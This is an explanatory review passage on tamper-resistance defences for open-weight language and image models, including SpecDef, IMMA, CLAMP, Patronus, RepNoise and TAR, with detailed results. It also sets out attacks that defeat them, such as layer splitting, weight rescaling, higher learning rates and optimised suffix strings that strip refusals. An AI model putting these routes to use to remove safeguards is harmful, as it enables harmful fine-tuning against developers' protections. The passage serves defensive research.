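BECON tries to shape the loss gradually through training. SpecDef, the method in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, involves no training and increases the loss's curvature by a factor of thousands or millions.

It starts from a link between the Hessian and the weights. In most deep networks, some block of the Hessian is a product $ABC$, where $B$ is one of the weight matrices and $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the rest of the network. The paper proves that

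$$\sigma_1(H) \;\ge\; s_A\, s_C\, \cos\theta_1 \cos\theta_2 \cdot \sigma_1(B)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is a matrix's largest singular value, $s_A$ and $s_C$ are singular values of $A$ and $C$, and the cosines measure how closely the matrices' stretching directions align. Unless those directions are perpendicular, a defender can make the Hessian's largest singular value arbitrarily large by raising that of one weight matrix. In small three-layer networks, raising that matrix's largest singular value from 10 to 1,000 raised the Hessian's from about 8 to 580 on average.

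Inflating a matrix would normally ruin the model, so SpecDef adds another layer to compensate. It writes a weight matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and multiplies the largest few by a factor $\alpha$ to get $\tilde\Sigma$. It then replaces the single layer with two:

$$W = \underbrace{\big(U\,\Sigma\,\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top\big)}_{\text{compensating layer}}\;\underbrace{\big(U\,\tilde\Sigma\,V^\top\big)}_{\text{inflated layer}}$$

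The product is the original matrix, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. In most of the language-model tests, SpecDef changed 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Applying it to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, took under 15 seconds. Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point.

An example with one weight shows why training then fails. A weight of 2 is replaced with the product of 20,000 and 0.0001. Because Adam adjusts for the size of the gradients, it moves every weight by roughly the learning rate. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, one step would change the original weight from 2 to about 2.00001. The same step on the small factor changes the product by $10^{-5} \times 20{,}000 = 0.2$, or 10%. When many entries change this much in every step, the model stops working. A learning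 rate low enough to prevent these jumps barely changes the rest of the network.

### How SpecDef performed

To test harmful fine-tuning, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. They stopped each run when a classifier flagged more than 60% of the model's answers as harmful, or when the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts ordinary text) doubled. They called a doubling divergence and counted it as a successful defence, reasoning that an attacker wants a model that works. The table gives the average number of steps before a run stopped and the share of harmful answers at that point. "Some" or "all" shows how many of the three runs diverged.

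| Learning rate | No protection | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 293 steps, 62% | 33, 67% (some) | 13, 62% (some) | 10, 4% (all) |
| $10^{-5}$ | 63 steps, 65% | 13, 62% (some) | 10, 27% (some) | 10, 3% (all) |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 40 steps, 75% | 10, 25% (some) | 10, 16% (all) | 10, 3% (all) |

With $\alpha$ at one million, every run had diverged by the first check, after ten steps. With smaller multipliers, SpecDef may have helped the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, runs with $\alpha$ at 1,000 took an average of 33 steps to pass the harmfulness threshold, compared with 293 for the unprotected model. This comparison is less reliable because the classifier sometimes flags broken text as harmful. But according to the paper, moderate inflation should speed up training, because it enlarges the gradients before it makes the steps diverge.

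The required multiplier depends on the task. For relearning the WMDP biology questions, a multiplier of 10,000 made every run diverge. It also protected GPT-OSS-20B against LoRA training on harmful answers, but 1,000 did not do so reliably.

Two features of the language-model tests favour the defence. Each run ends as soon as perplexity doubles, so the results don't show whether further training would have repaired the model. The tests on Llama-3.1-8B also used no learning rate below $10^{-6}$, the lowest at which the unprotected model learned. In the one-weight example, a rate of $10^{-9}$ would change the product by 0.00002 a step, about as much as an ordinary rate changes an unprotected weight. An attacker who noticed how sensitive the compensating layers are would probably try such low rates.

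For image generation, the researchers used a version of Stable Diffusion from which an earlier method had removed nudity. LoRA training on 50 images brought nudity back in 119 of about 200 generated pictures. With all 48 cross-attention matrices inflated by 10,000, none of the pictures contained nudity. Partial protection was unreliable. Inflating five matrices by 100 led to an average of 420 detections of nudity after the attack, compared with 311 with no protection.

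They ran a similar test on Van Gogh's style. At the strongest setting, the attacked model produced only black pictures, a complete failure for the attacker. Yet the similarity gap ratio was just 10.8% measured with CLIP and 44.1% with DINO. The single-digit CLIP figures reported for other defences are therefore less negligible than they look.

Some optimisers estimate the curvature and adjust their steps to it, so they might get around SpecDef. The paper reports tests of three of them (Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon) on relearning the biology questions. Sophia diverged in every run with $\alpha$ at 1,000, and AdaHessian in every run at 10,000. At 1,000, Muon reached 62% accuracy in an average of 140 steps, fewer than the 316 it needed on the unprotected model. Muon's runs did not all diverge until $\alpha$ reached 100,000.

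### Aiming the curvature at harmful data

The methods of Zheng et al. and Nguyen et al. are designed to slow training only on harmful data. SpecDef slows all training, including training on the harmless tasks people download open models for. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* suggests future work that combines the two approaches by matching the inflated singular values to the directions that harmful data uses.

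In the inequality for the Hessian, the factors $A$ and $C$ depend on the data, and the cosines are large only if the inflated direction lines up with them. To slow only harmful training, a defender would look for directions that are active when the model processes harmful text and nearly inactive otherwise, and inflate only those. Harmless training would then produce small gradients in those directions and could proceed at normal learning rates. As in the linear case, this works only to the extent that the two kinds of data differ. A model probably processes questions about growing dangerous pathogens and questions about growing harmless bacteria in largely the same directions. The defender would also have to find the directions from a limited sample of harmful data, and they might not match those in the attacker's data.

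### Why an attacker can undo the inflation

The paper acknowledges that an attacker can undo SpecDef by multiplying each inflated layer by its compensating layer, which recovers the original weights. This is the simplest attack, and it takes one matrix multiplication per protected layer. A defender could try to prevent it by hiding the compensation, for example by spreading it over several layers. The paper didn't attempt this, because it proves that a more general attack would still work.

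Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with $n$ layers. The theorem states that an attacker can bring it down to $M^{1/k}$ by inserting at most $(k-1)\,n$ extra linear layers. The attacker splits each matrix into $k$ factors that share the stretching equally:

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \big(U\,\Sigma^{1/k}\,U^\top\big)^{k-1}\,\big(U\,\Sigma^{1/k}\,V^\top\big)$$

If an attacker splits a weight matrix whose largest singular value is $M = 10{,}000$ into $k = 4$ factors, each factor has a largest singular value of 10, since $10^4 = 10{,}000$. A compensating singular value of 0.0001 becomes 0.1 in each factor. The model's outputs don't change, and the attacker needs no training data to split the matrix. Splitting adds at most 96 layers to a 32-layer network.

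This puts the defender at a disadvantage, because the defender's multiplier $M$ has to grow exponentially to make the attacker's model grow linearly. For example, if the defender squares $M$ from 10,000 to 100 million, the attacker only has to double $k$ from 4 to 8.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will work again once the singular values are small, so the researchers tested this separately. They protected a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tried to retrain the model to answer the biology questions. With a multiplier of 100,000, adding one layer was enough to reach 62% accuracy in 130 steps. A multiplier of one million required two added layers, and one billion required three.

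Protecting every layer made the attack take more memory and time, because moderate singular values in many layers multiply together. The test model was SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of fine-tuning. Protection alone increased its size from 360 million to 876 million weights. With the multiplier at ten million, the attacker had to expand it to 4.99 billion. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases are easy to manage for a model this small. On a model with hundreds of billions of weights, a nearly sixfold increase in memory would stop many amateurs, but not a government or a company with its own data centre.

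### How far the limit reaches

The theorem about splitting layers applies to methods that store the slowdown in the weight matrices. A companion theorem shows that the slowdown can't be stored anywhere else if the defender wants to increase the curvature without limit and leave the outputs unchanged. Its proof assumes that the inputs are bounded in size and that the activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers, don't greatly amplify differences. Transformers and other common networks satisfy similar conditions under mild technical assumptions. The attack should therefore work on SpecDef, on versions that hide the compensation, and on versions that aim the curvature at harmful data.

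*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* concludes more broadly that the attack defeats any method designed to maximise the time that harmful training takes. This conclusion relies partly on arguments against the alternatives. One alternative is to place the model in a poor local minimum of the harmful loss, which is how the previous section described task blocking. The paper argues that such minima are rare in deep networks and computationally intractable to find, and that an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training. Another is to move the weights far from any good solution to the harmful task, but pre-trained weights start close to such solutions, and attempts to increase the distance have worked poorly. These arguments are good reasons to doubt the alternatives, but they don't prove that none could work.

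The formal result also doesn't cover plateaus, because a flat region has low curvature. An attacker may be able to remove them with SpecDef itself. RepNoise, an earlier defence for language models, appears to work partly by reducing curvature. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, it kept the share of harmful answers below 10% for 2,597 steps. After researchers inflated some of the defended model's singular values by 1,000, the share passed 60% within 40 steps on average, and none of the runs diverged. Nobody has reported the same test on BECON, but its plateau looks vulnerable to the same attack.

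A defence could avoid the limit by not depending on training speed. If a model has never learned the hazardous material, splitting its layers recovers nothing, and the attacker still has to supply the knowledge. The paper points to tools from conventional security, such as hardware that runs only approved versions of a model, or encryption that lets users run a model but not read or change its weights. Such tools would remove much of what makes an open release useful. A defender could also make each training step take more computation instead of requiring more steps, as in the method that replaces layers with deep stacks of thin ones. The theorem doesn't cover that approach, although an attacker could try to merge or retrain the stacks.

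## Blocking styles and subjects in image generators

Researchers have tested immunization mostly on image generators, partly because people already misuse them. Users have adapted open models to copy living artists' styles, imitate celebrities and produce sexual images. *Patronus* cites the Internet Watch Foundation's discovery of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on the dark web. Image generators are also convenient to study because an attack needs about 20 pictures and anyone can see from the output whether it worked.

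A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a diffusion module uses them to remove noise from a compressed image, and a decoder expands the result into a full picture. Developers can "erase" a concept by training the diffusion module to respond to a prompt such as "Van Gogh" as it would to an empty one. A little LoRA training brings the concept back, as described in the first section.

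Other tools teach a model subjects it has never seen, such as a particular person or object. DreamBooth fine-tunes the model on a few photographs and ties them to a new word, while Textual Inversion leaves the model unchanged and learns only the numbers that represent the new word. Both worked with four to six photographs per subject in tests by Zheng and Yeh.

Artists can try to protect themselves with programs such as Glaze and MIST, which add faint noise to a picture to disrupt training on it. But every artist has to do this before publishing, and Zheng and Yeh found that compressing the pictures as JPEGs defeated MIST. They proposed that developers protect the model instead.

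### IMMA: rehearsing an attack on one concept

Their method, IMMA, has two nested loops like those in task blocking. If $c$ is the blocked concept, $\theta$ the weights that the defender changes and $\phi$ the weights that the attacker trains, the goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\; L(x_2, c;\, \theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; L(x_1, c;\, \theta, \phi)$$

$L$ is the error in predicting the noise in a picture, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are separate batches of pictures of the concept. Each round has four steps:

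1. Draw the two batches.
2. Take the simulated attacker's weights from the previous round and train them for one more step on the first batch.
3. Where the attacker and the defender change the same weights, copy the attacker's values into the model.
4. Measure the error on the second batch, and adjust the model's cross-attention layers, which combine the prompt with the image, to increase it.

The simulated attacker continues from where it stopped in the previous round, because running a full attack every round would take too long. Without step 2's carry-over or step 3, a real attacker could relearn the concept. Raising the error without a simulated attacker damaged the model so badly that it produced poor pictures even after training on a different subject. Zheng and Yeh report that IMMA takes about as much time and memory as an ordinary adaptation.

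In the test on ten erased objects, the defender and the attacker each had their own 20 pictures. IMMA cut the share of recognisable pictures of the erased object after LoRA training from 45.5% to 2.2%. It also lowered the average share for the other nine objects from 70.6% to 49.3%. Blocking garbage trucks did the most harm, lowering the share for the other nine from 63.8% to 25.5%.

The results for nudity were weaker. After an attack on a model from which nudity had been erased, a detector found about 60% less nudity in its pictures than in the original Stable Diffusion's. With IMMA, the detector found about 80% less, or about half as much as without the protection.

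For new subjects, Zheng and Yeh used objects and places rather than people. The average similarity gap ratio (SGR), measured with DINO, was 36.6% against Textual Inversion, 27.7% against DreamBooth with LoRA and 12.0% against full DreamBooth. Protection was weakest against full DreamBooth, which changes the most weights. With that method, a chair and a lighthouse had negative ratios, meaning that the attacker did better with the immunized model.

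In these experiments, a model immunized against DreamBooth also resisted Textual Inversion, and vice versa, so the resistance extended to a method not used in rehearsal. But in the tests on erased concepts, the defender's and the attacker's pictures came from the same version of Stable Diffusion and the same prompt. A real attacker has no reason to use the same ones as the defender.

### Several concepts, longer attacks and unsafe images

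A developer would want to block many artists at once. MIMA, a follow-up to IMMA, adapts copies of the model to several concepts, merges the copies, and makes the merged model a poor starting point for learning any of those concepts. In one comparison, a model that IMMA had immunized against Van Gogh could still relearn Monet and Picasso, while MIMA protected all three.

IMMA's simulated attacker takes a single step per round, but real attackers may train for thousands. Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, tried to limit everything that happens after the simulation ends. Their method, CLAMP, shapes the loss so that each harmful update is smaller than the last. If $u_t$ is the update at step $t$ and each update is at most $c$ times as long as the one before, with $c$ below 1, then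 the updates form a shrinking geometric series:

$$\|u_K\| + \|u_{K+1}\| + \dots \;\le\; \|u_K\|\,(1 + c + c^2 + \dots) = \frac{\|u_K\|}{1 - c}$$

If the last simulated update has length 1 and $c$ is 0.9, the attacker can move at most 10 units further, however long the training lasts. CLAMP estimates $c$ by nudging the simulated attacker's weights and measuring how much the nudge grows or shrinks after one update. It then uses the distance limit to estimate how much the harmful loss could still fall, and trains the model to keep that fall small. Another term keeps the harmful loss high at the start, because the loss would also have little room to fall if the model already performed the harmful task well.

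A Paper Notes summary of *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* reports an SGR of 26.7 for CLAMP on Stable Diffusion, compared with 4.6 for IMMA. CLAMP's SGR rose slightly during fine-tuning, from 25.2 to 28.6, as expected if the attacker had stopped making progress. The limit on the attacker's progress holds only while the attacker stays in the region where updates shrink.

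*Patronus* targets sexual images in general rather than one style. It trains the decoder to turn the compressed form of an unsafe image into a blank picture, which works like an output filter that attackers can't simply delete from the code. It then protects both the decoder and the diffusion module with simulated 20-step attacks that vary the optimiser, batch size and learning rate (from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$).

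The main test fine-tuned the diffusion module on 200 sexual images and scored how well its pictures matched unsafe prompts. A blank picture scores about 15 or 16. The erased model from the earlier method reached 32.5 after one step, and a second defence, SafeGen, reached 34.2 after about ten steps. The *Patronus* model stayed near 17.5, and its ordinary pictures remained about as good as the original model's.

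The protection held against attackers with fewer than 2,000 pictures and 500 training steps. Beyond that, the model occasionally produced unsafe pictures. *Patronus* presents this as ten times the data and 25 times the computation that attackers needed against earlier defences, but both amounts are still small in absolute terms. The public image collection that the researchers used as unsafe data has about 50,000 pictures. An attacker could also replace the protected decoder with the publicly available original, and would then only have to attack the diffusion module.

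### Changing one part of the attack

In November 2026, Li and colleagues reported tests of IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues against attacks that the defender had not rehearsed. They used official code or released models. Li's co-author Chris Thomas had also worked on CLAMP.

They protected Stable Diffusion v1.4 against fine-tuning on the styles of five artists: Vincent van Gogh, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng, Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan. The plain attack used the settings of the original papers, with 20 pictures and a small LoRA adapter. They then varied the attacker's data, training settings or starting weights one at a time, and made the same change when attacking the unprotected model. They averaged SGR over three measures of similarity and five points in training.

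The plain ratios averaged 20.0 for IMMA and 29.5 for CLAMP. Such low figures don't necessarily mean weak protection, because SGR stays far below 100 even when an attack produces only black pictures, as the SpecDef test on Van Gogh's style showed.

Li and colleagues changed the attacker's data in three ways:

- They made the training pictures with SDXL, a newer image generator, instead of Stable Diffusion v1.4.
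- They replaced the artist's name in the captions with a description. For Van Gogh this mentioned swirling brushstrokes, thick paint, and vivid blue and yellow.
- They altered each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 255, choosing the changes that most increased the protected model's error. This was meant to produce a stronger training signal and pull the model out of the region where it learns badly.

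Each of these changes lowered SGR for both methods and all five artists. The table shows the effects of all three changes combined, of a ten times higher learning rate alone, and of rescaled starting weights alone.

| Method and artist | Plain attack | Combined data changes | Tenfold learning rate | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, Van Gogh | 17.63 | 6.46 | 5.09 | 7.36 |
| IMMA, Edlin | 18.62 | 12.91 | 4.02 | 7.65 |
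| IMMA, Eng | 21.80 | 6.80 | 3.89 | 7.87 |
| IMMA, Kinkade | 18.43 | 6.23 | 0.75 | 4.81 |
| IMMA, McKernan | 23.57 | −1.53 | 3.54 | 12.91 |
| CLAMP, Van Gogh | 18.41 | 7.07 | 5.44 | 5.26 |
| CLAMP, Edlin | 40.08 | 17.93 | 6.70 | 16.85 |
| CLAMP, Eng | 21.47 | 6.40 | 1.17 | 1.96 |
| CLAMP, Kinkade | 30.52 | 14.23 | 8.76 | 7.01 |
| CLAMP, McKernan | 37.18 | 31.92 | 23.76 | 16.91 |

The combined data changes lowered IMMA's SGR on McKernan from 23.57 to −1.53, so the attacker did slightly better with the protected model than with the original.

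Removing the artist's name from the captions, with no other change, lowered IMMA's SGR for Van Gogh from 17.63 to 6.46. Li and colleagues examined the weights and found that IMMA's changes amplified the protected artist's name 58 to 111 times, compared with 11 to 15 times for other artists' names. Much of the protection therefore seems tied to the artist's name rather than the style.

### Larger steps and rescaled weights

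Raising the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$, which requires no knowledge of the defence, reduced the average SGR to 3.5 for IMMA and 9.2 for CLAMP. The unprotected model's similarity scores fell by at most 0.024, while the protected models' scores rose by 0.072 to 0.209. An attacker who tried a few ordinary learning rates would therefore find one that works. The plateau method of Nguyen and colleagues also weakened at higher learning rates.

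CLAMP's theory suggests a reason. As the previous section showed, gradient descent diverges when the learning rate is too high for the curvature. If the defender has prepared a valley with a curvature of 5,000, each step at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ halves the attacker's distance from the bottom, while each step at $10^{-3}$ quadruples it and moves the attacker out of the valley. This simplifies LoRA training, but it shows why a guarantee about shrinking updates applies only at some learning rates.

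MIMA fared worst. Its SGR, averaged over four groups of two or three artists, was 20.77 under the plain attack, 8.20 when the captions omitted the artists' names, and −5.30 at the higher learning rate. At the higher rate, the attacker got closer to the style of every artist in every group by starting from the protected model than by starting from an unprotected one.

The attack on the starting weights relies on attention layers multiplying pairs of weight matrices together. The attacker multiplies one matrix in each pair by ten and divides the other by ten. This leaves the model's outputs the same, but, as with SpecDef, the same training step then has a larger effect through the shrunken matrix.

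Rescaling lowered the average SGR to 8.1 for IMMA and 9.6 for CLAMP. This result is not fully independent of the learning-rate test, because rescaling also makes the same update ten times as powerful in half of the matrices, although it weakens updates to the other half. Raising the LoRA adapter's rank from 4 to 32 also helped attackers, but less. It lowered IMMA's SGR on McKernan from 23.57 to 13.17, and CLAMP's from 37.18 to 29.69.

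CLAMP kept much of its protection in some cases. On McKernan, the combined data changes lowered its SGR only from 37.18 to 31.92, and new pictures alone lowered it slightly further, to 29.88. Results for Edlin at the higher learning rate varied widely, with an average of 6.70 and a standard deviation of 11.89, so CLAMP must have resisted some attacks better than the average suggests. But Li and colleagues did not combine the data changes with a higher learning rate or rescaled weights, as an attacker could, so the 31.92 reflects only one set of changes.

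### Classifiers

The classification tests used a ResNet-18 image network and four tasks: recognising car models in Stanford Cars, dishes in Food-101, flowers in Flowers-102, and makes and models of vehicles in VMMRdb-196, a set of internet photographs. The attacker used linear probing, the attack that the condition-number method targets.

That method squeezes the features of harmful images into a few directions. Li and colleagues reversed this by changing the pixel values of the attacker's training images by at most 1 on the scale of 255, so that the features spread out again and a simulated classifier learned more from them. They also tested the optimiser Adam and a defender who had only synthetic images of the harmful task. The table gives SGR for the condition-number method.

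| Harmful task | Plain attack | Altered images | Adam | Synthetic images for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 20.99 | −2.25 | 14.54 | 6.71 |
| Food-101 | 4.65 | 2.53 | 2.92 | not tested |
| Flowers-102 | 5.61 | −1.43 | 0.93 | −4.98 |
| VMMRdb-196 | 35.58 | 26.55 | 10.09 | 6.45 |

On two of the four tasks, the method offered little protection even against the plain attack. It held up best against the altered images on VMMRdb-196, where they restored only about half of the lost spread in the features. But training with the Adam optimizer removed most of that protection with no special preparation. The last column may matter most in practice, because a developer will often have to guess what an attacker's data looks like.

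Altering the images reduced CLAMP's SGR on Stanford Cars from 38.05 to 16.95, and raising the learning rate tenfold reduced it to 23.19. On VMMRdb-196, SGR was −8.80 with altered images. Random noise of the same size had much less effect, so the image attacks depended on the protected model's gradients.

### Language models

Li and colleagues also applied CLAMP to three small chat models, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, which have roughly 1.5 to 2 billion weights each. The attacker fine-tuned each on 238 harmful requests with answers, and two moderation models judged the responses to 358 other requests. After plain fine-tuning, the protected models gave harmful answers between 0.56% and 4.81% of the time.

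In the stronger attack, the attacker first searched for a 20-token string that made the protected model more likely to give harmful answers and less likely to begin with a refusal. After fine-tuning on requests with this string attached, the models gave harmful answers between 59.84% and 82.34% of the time. The best of 128,000 random strings was at least 45 points less effective.

The plain attack was also weak. For one of the models, SGR was 79.55 and the protected version's harmful rate was 1.24%, which implies a rate of only about 6% for the unprotected version. CLAMP had a large relative effect here, but most of the apparent safety came from the attack barely working on either version. With the optimised string, CLAMP had no protective effect, as the harmful rate was 57.76% for the unprotected model and 59.84% for the protected one.

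### Whether the defences overfit

Li and colleagues conclude that immunization overfits to the simulated attacker, blocking the particular attack the defender simulated rather than the harmful task. If so, simulating the attacker's actual choices should restore the protection. They tried this twice without success, but the two failures have different implications.

In one test, the defender immunized the model with five captions for each artist instead of one. SGR stayed between 15 and 22 when the attacker used one of those captions, but averaged 8.8 when the attacker's captions omitted the artist's name, compared with 9.1 when the defender had used only one caption. All five of the defender's captions contained the name, as in "A painting by Van Gogh" and "An oil painting by Van Gogh". The result fits the overfitting explanation well, especially given how strongly IMMA amplifies the name,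 but it doesn't show that immunizing with nameless captions would fail.

The other test is harder to explain as overfitting. The defender rehearsed a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, and the attacker used the same rate. Averaged over the five artists, SGR was 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP, compared with 6.8 and 20.6 against the same attack when the defender had rehearsed the original rate of $10^{-4}$. Matching the attacker's rate made the protection slightly worse, but it should have helped if the methods had overfit to the rehearsed rate. A simpler explanation is that these methods are weak against larger steps whatever rate the defender rehearses. Or the methods may have needed retuning for the new rate, which Li and colleagues did not report doing.

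An attacker computes the optimised pixels and strings from the protected weights after release, so they could exploit weaknesses even in a defence that had learned to block the whole harmful task and not just one version of the attack. The clearest evidence of overfitting comes instead from the captions and from the classifiers that a defender immunized with synthetic images. The conclusion in the paper's title, that immunization can't reliably protect models, does not depend on why the defences fail, at least for the four methods tested.

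A defender can reduce overfitting by rehearsing more varied attacks. *Patronus* varies the optimisers and learning rates. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) simulates different datasets, fine-tuning methods and settings. It approximates where a whole fine-tuning run will end, which avoids working backwards through every step. *GIFT* (2025) instead uses an inner loop to train the model to keep generating safe concepts and an outer loop to make harmful ones hard to learn. It reports better resistance than IMMA on objects, art styles and sexual content.

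Li and colleagues did not test any of these three methods. More varied rehearsal might help with unfamiliar captions and pictures, but the learning-rate test gives little reason to expect it to stop an attacker who takes larger training steps.

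## Protecting language models against harmful fine-tuning

An image classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so failure on the restricted domain is easy to define. A language model instead builds its answers from a large vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them, and instructions for making a nerve agent use mostly the same tokens as a chemistry lesson. Training a model to predict harmful text badly can therefore make it worse at English and chemistry too.

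The defender also has to decide what counts as harmful and collect examples of it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* notes that people disagree about what harm is, and that sharing harmful examples could help attackers. When the paper appeared, datasets with validated measures of harm mainly covered harmful questions and toxic text, and data on other harms, such as fraud, was harder to find.

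Attackers also have more options. They can train all the weights or a small LoRA adapter, use textbooks or questions with answers, and train by imitation or reinforcement learning. The defences RepNoise, TAR and SEAM all target supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model to reproduce a set of texts.

Some attackers want to teach a model something new, while others only want it to stop refusing. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, argue that removing refusals is often enough, because pre-trained models already contain a lot of harmful knowledge. RepNoise's and SEAM's developers tested only whether a model went back to giving harmful answers. TAR's developers tested that and, separately, hazardous knowledge. The results below are the developers' original claims, and the next section covers later tests by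 other researchers.

### RepNoise: turning harmful text into noise

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's capabilities, which an attacker can remove. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the underlying knowledge.

Their method, RepNoise, changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Let $X$ be a harmful text, $Z$ the activations it produces and $Y$ the model's output. The model computes $Y$ from $Z$ alone, so the output can't carry more information about the text than the activations do:

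$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

If harmful text produced activations that were pure random noise, $I(X;Z)$ would be zero, and the later layers would have nothing to work with.

RepNoise needs pairs of examples, each consisting of a harmful question with a harmful answer and the same question with a refusal. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{stability}} + \beta\, L_{\text{noise}} - \alpha \log L_{\text{ascent}}$$

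A training step works as follows:

1. Measure how badly the model predicts the refusals. This is $L_{\text{stability}}$.
2. Run the harmful answers through the model, ignoring the tokens that the two halves of each pair share, which are mostly the question.
3. At every layer, apply the model's output layer directly to the activations and measure how badly they predict the harmful answer. The average over layers is $L_{\text{ascent}}$.
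4. At every layer, measure the distance between the activations and a sample of Gaussian noise. The average is $L_{\text{noise}}$.
5. Change the weights to lower $L$.

Ignoring the question matters because the model must understand it to refuse. The logarithm keeps the ascent term from outweighing the others as the error grows, much as the cap does in NTL.

Much of RepNoise comes from NTL. The ascent term is NTL's maximised error, and the distance in step 4 is NTL's MMD, which RepNoise lowers instead of raising. The new parts are the noise target, the pairing with refusals and the protection of every layer. Protecting every layer seems essential. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers during protection, a weak attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.73, compared with 0.08 when they protected all layers.

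They also argue that the weights that minimise $I(X;Z)$ minimise the probability that training will reach a harmful model. Their proof relies on NTL's flawed theorem about error and information, and it drops some terms from the formula for how training changes the weights. The theory is a reason to try the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss works.

RepNoise takes little compute because it does not simulate attacks. One pass over 10,000 pairs took just under two hours on four A40 graphics processors, while an attack with 10,000 examples took 26 minutes. Finding good settings takes more compute, because the paper's grid has 630 combinations.

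### What RepNoise resisted

The main attacks trained Llama-2-7B-chat on BeaverTails, whose harmful questions and answers cover 14 categories, including violent crime and animal abuse. Each attack made one pass over 1,000 or 10,000 examples in batches of four, which took 250 or 2,500 steps. A classifier then scored the model's answers to new questions on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The table gives average scores for some of the attacks.

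| Model | Before attack | 1,000 examples, rate $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10,000 examples, rate $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10,000 examples, rate $8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, unprotected | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B, RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-13B, unprotected | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-13B, RepNoise | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-4B, unprotected | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
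| Qwen-4B, RepNoise | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

In the main Llama-2-7B tests, the defender protected the model with the same examples the attacker later used, which is the best case for a defence. But RepNoise also did well when the examples differed. When the defender and attacker each used a different half of a 10,000-example set, scores stayed at or below 0.12. When the defender left out whole categories, such as violence or privacy, and the attacker used only those, scores stayed at or below 0.14.

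Some of the lowest scores came from models that had stopped working. When asked about stealing corn from the roadside, an attacked Qwen-4B answered, "Corn: corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". An attacker would not want this model, but the classifier can't distinguish it from one that refuses.

The protection did not extend to different kinds of harmful data. A model protected with BeaverTails scored 0.74 after 25 passes of fine-tuning on 100 examples from HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions, but only 0.06 after the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples. Adding 230 other HEX-PHI examples to the defence brought the score for the HEX-PHI attack down to 0.01. A defender would therefore need samples of nearly every kind of data an attacker might use. Protecting a model with BeaverTails also made a weak attack using toxic text more effective, raising its score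 from 0.40 on the unprotected model to 0.63.

Within BeaverTails, raising the learning rate to $3 \times 10^{-4}$ with 10,000 examples defeated the defence (0.74), and so did a second pass over the data at $8 \times 10^{-5}$. Changing only the random seed used during protection raised the score after one of the main attacks from 0.11 to 0.75. Rosati and colleagues report these results and say that RepNoise should not yet count as a comprehensive defence.

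The evidence that RepNoise removes information is weaker than it first appears. A simple classifier trained to detect harmful text from the activations was significantly less accurate on a version of RepNoise with a noise weight $\beta$ of 4. On the version used for the main results, with $\beta$ at 0.001, accuracy dropped by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant. In the search over settings, a model with $\beta$ at 4 scored 0.65 after a strong attack, compared with 0.12 at 0.001. The higher score means that the version that lost more information resisted the attack less well. The classifier test is also indirect, because recognising harmful text is a different skill from writing it.

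A test on the original Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, also suggests that RepNoise mostly protects existing refusals. RepNoise lowered the model's harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08, but fine-tuning on 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate raised it to 0.63.

### TAR: rehearsing attacks on a large model

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) returns to the two nested loops of MLAC and SOPHON. Its method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins with unlearning and then trains the model to withstand attempts to reverse it.

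In the unlearning stage, the defender assigns a fixed random vector to each token. The defender then trains the model to align its activations for hazardous text with these vectors, while continuing to train it on ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average.

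The second stage repeats these steps 750 times:

1. Choose one of six simulated attackers and fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps.
2. At intervals along the way, such as every fourth step, use a separate batch of hazardous text to measure how far the attack has got.
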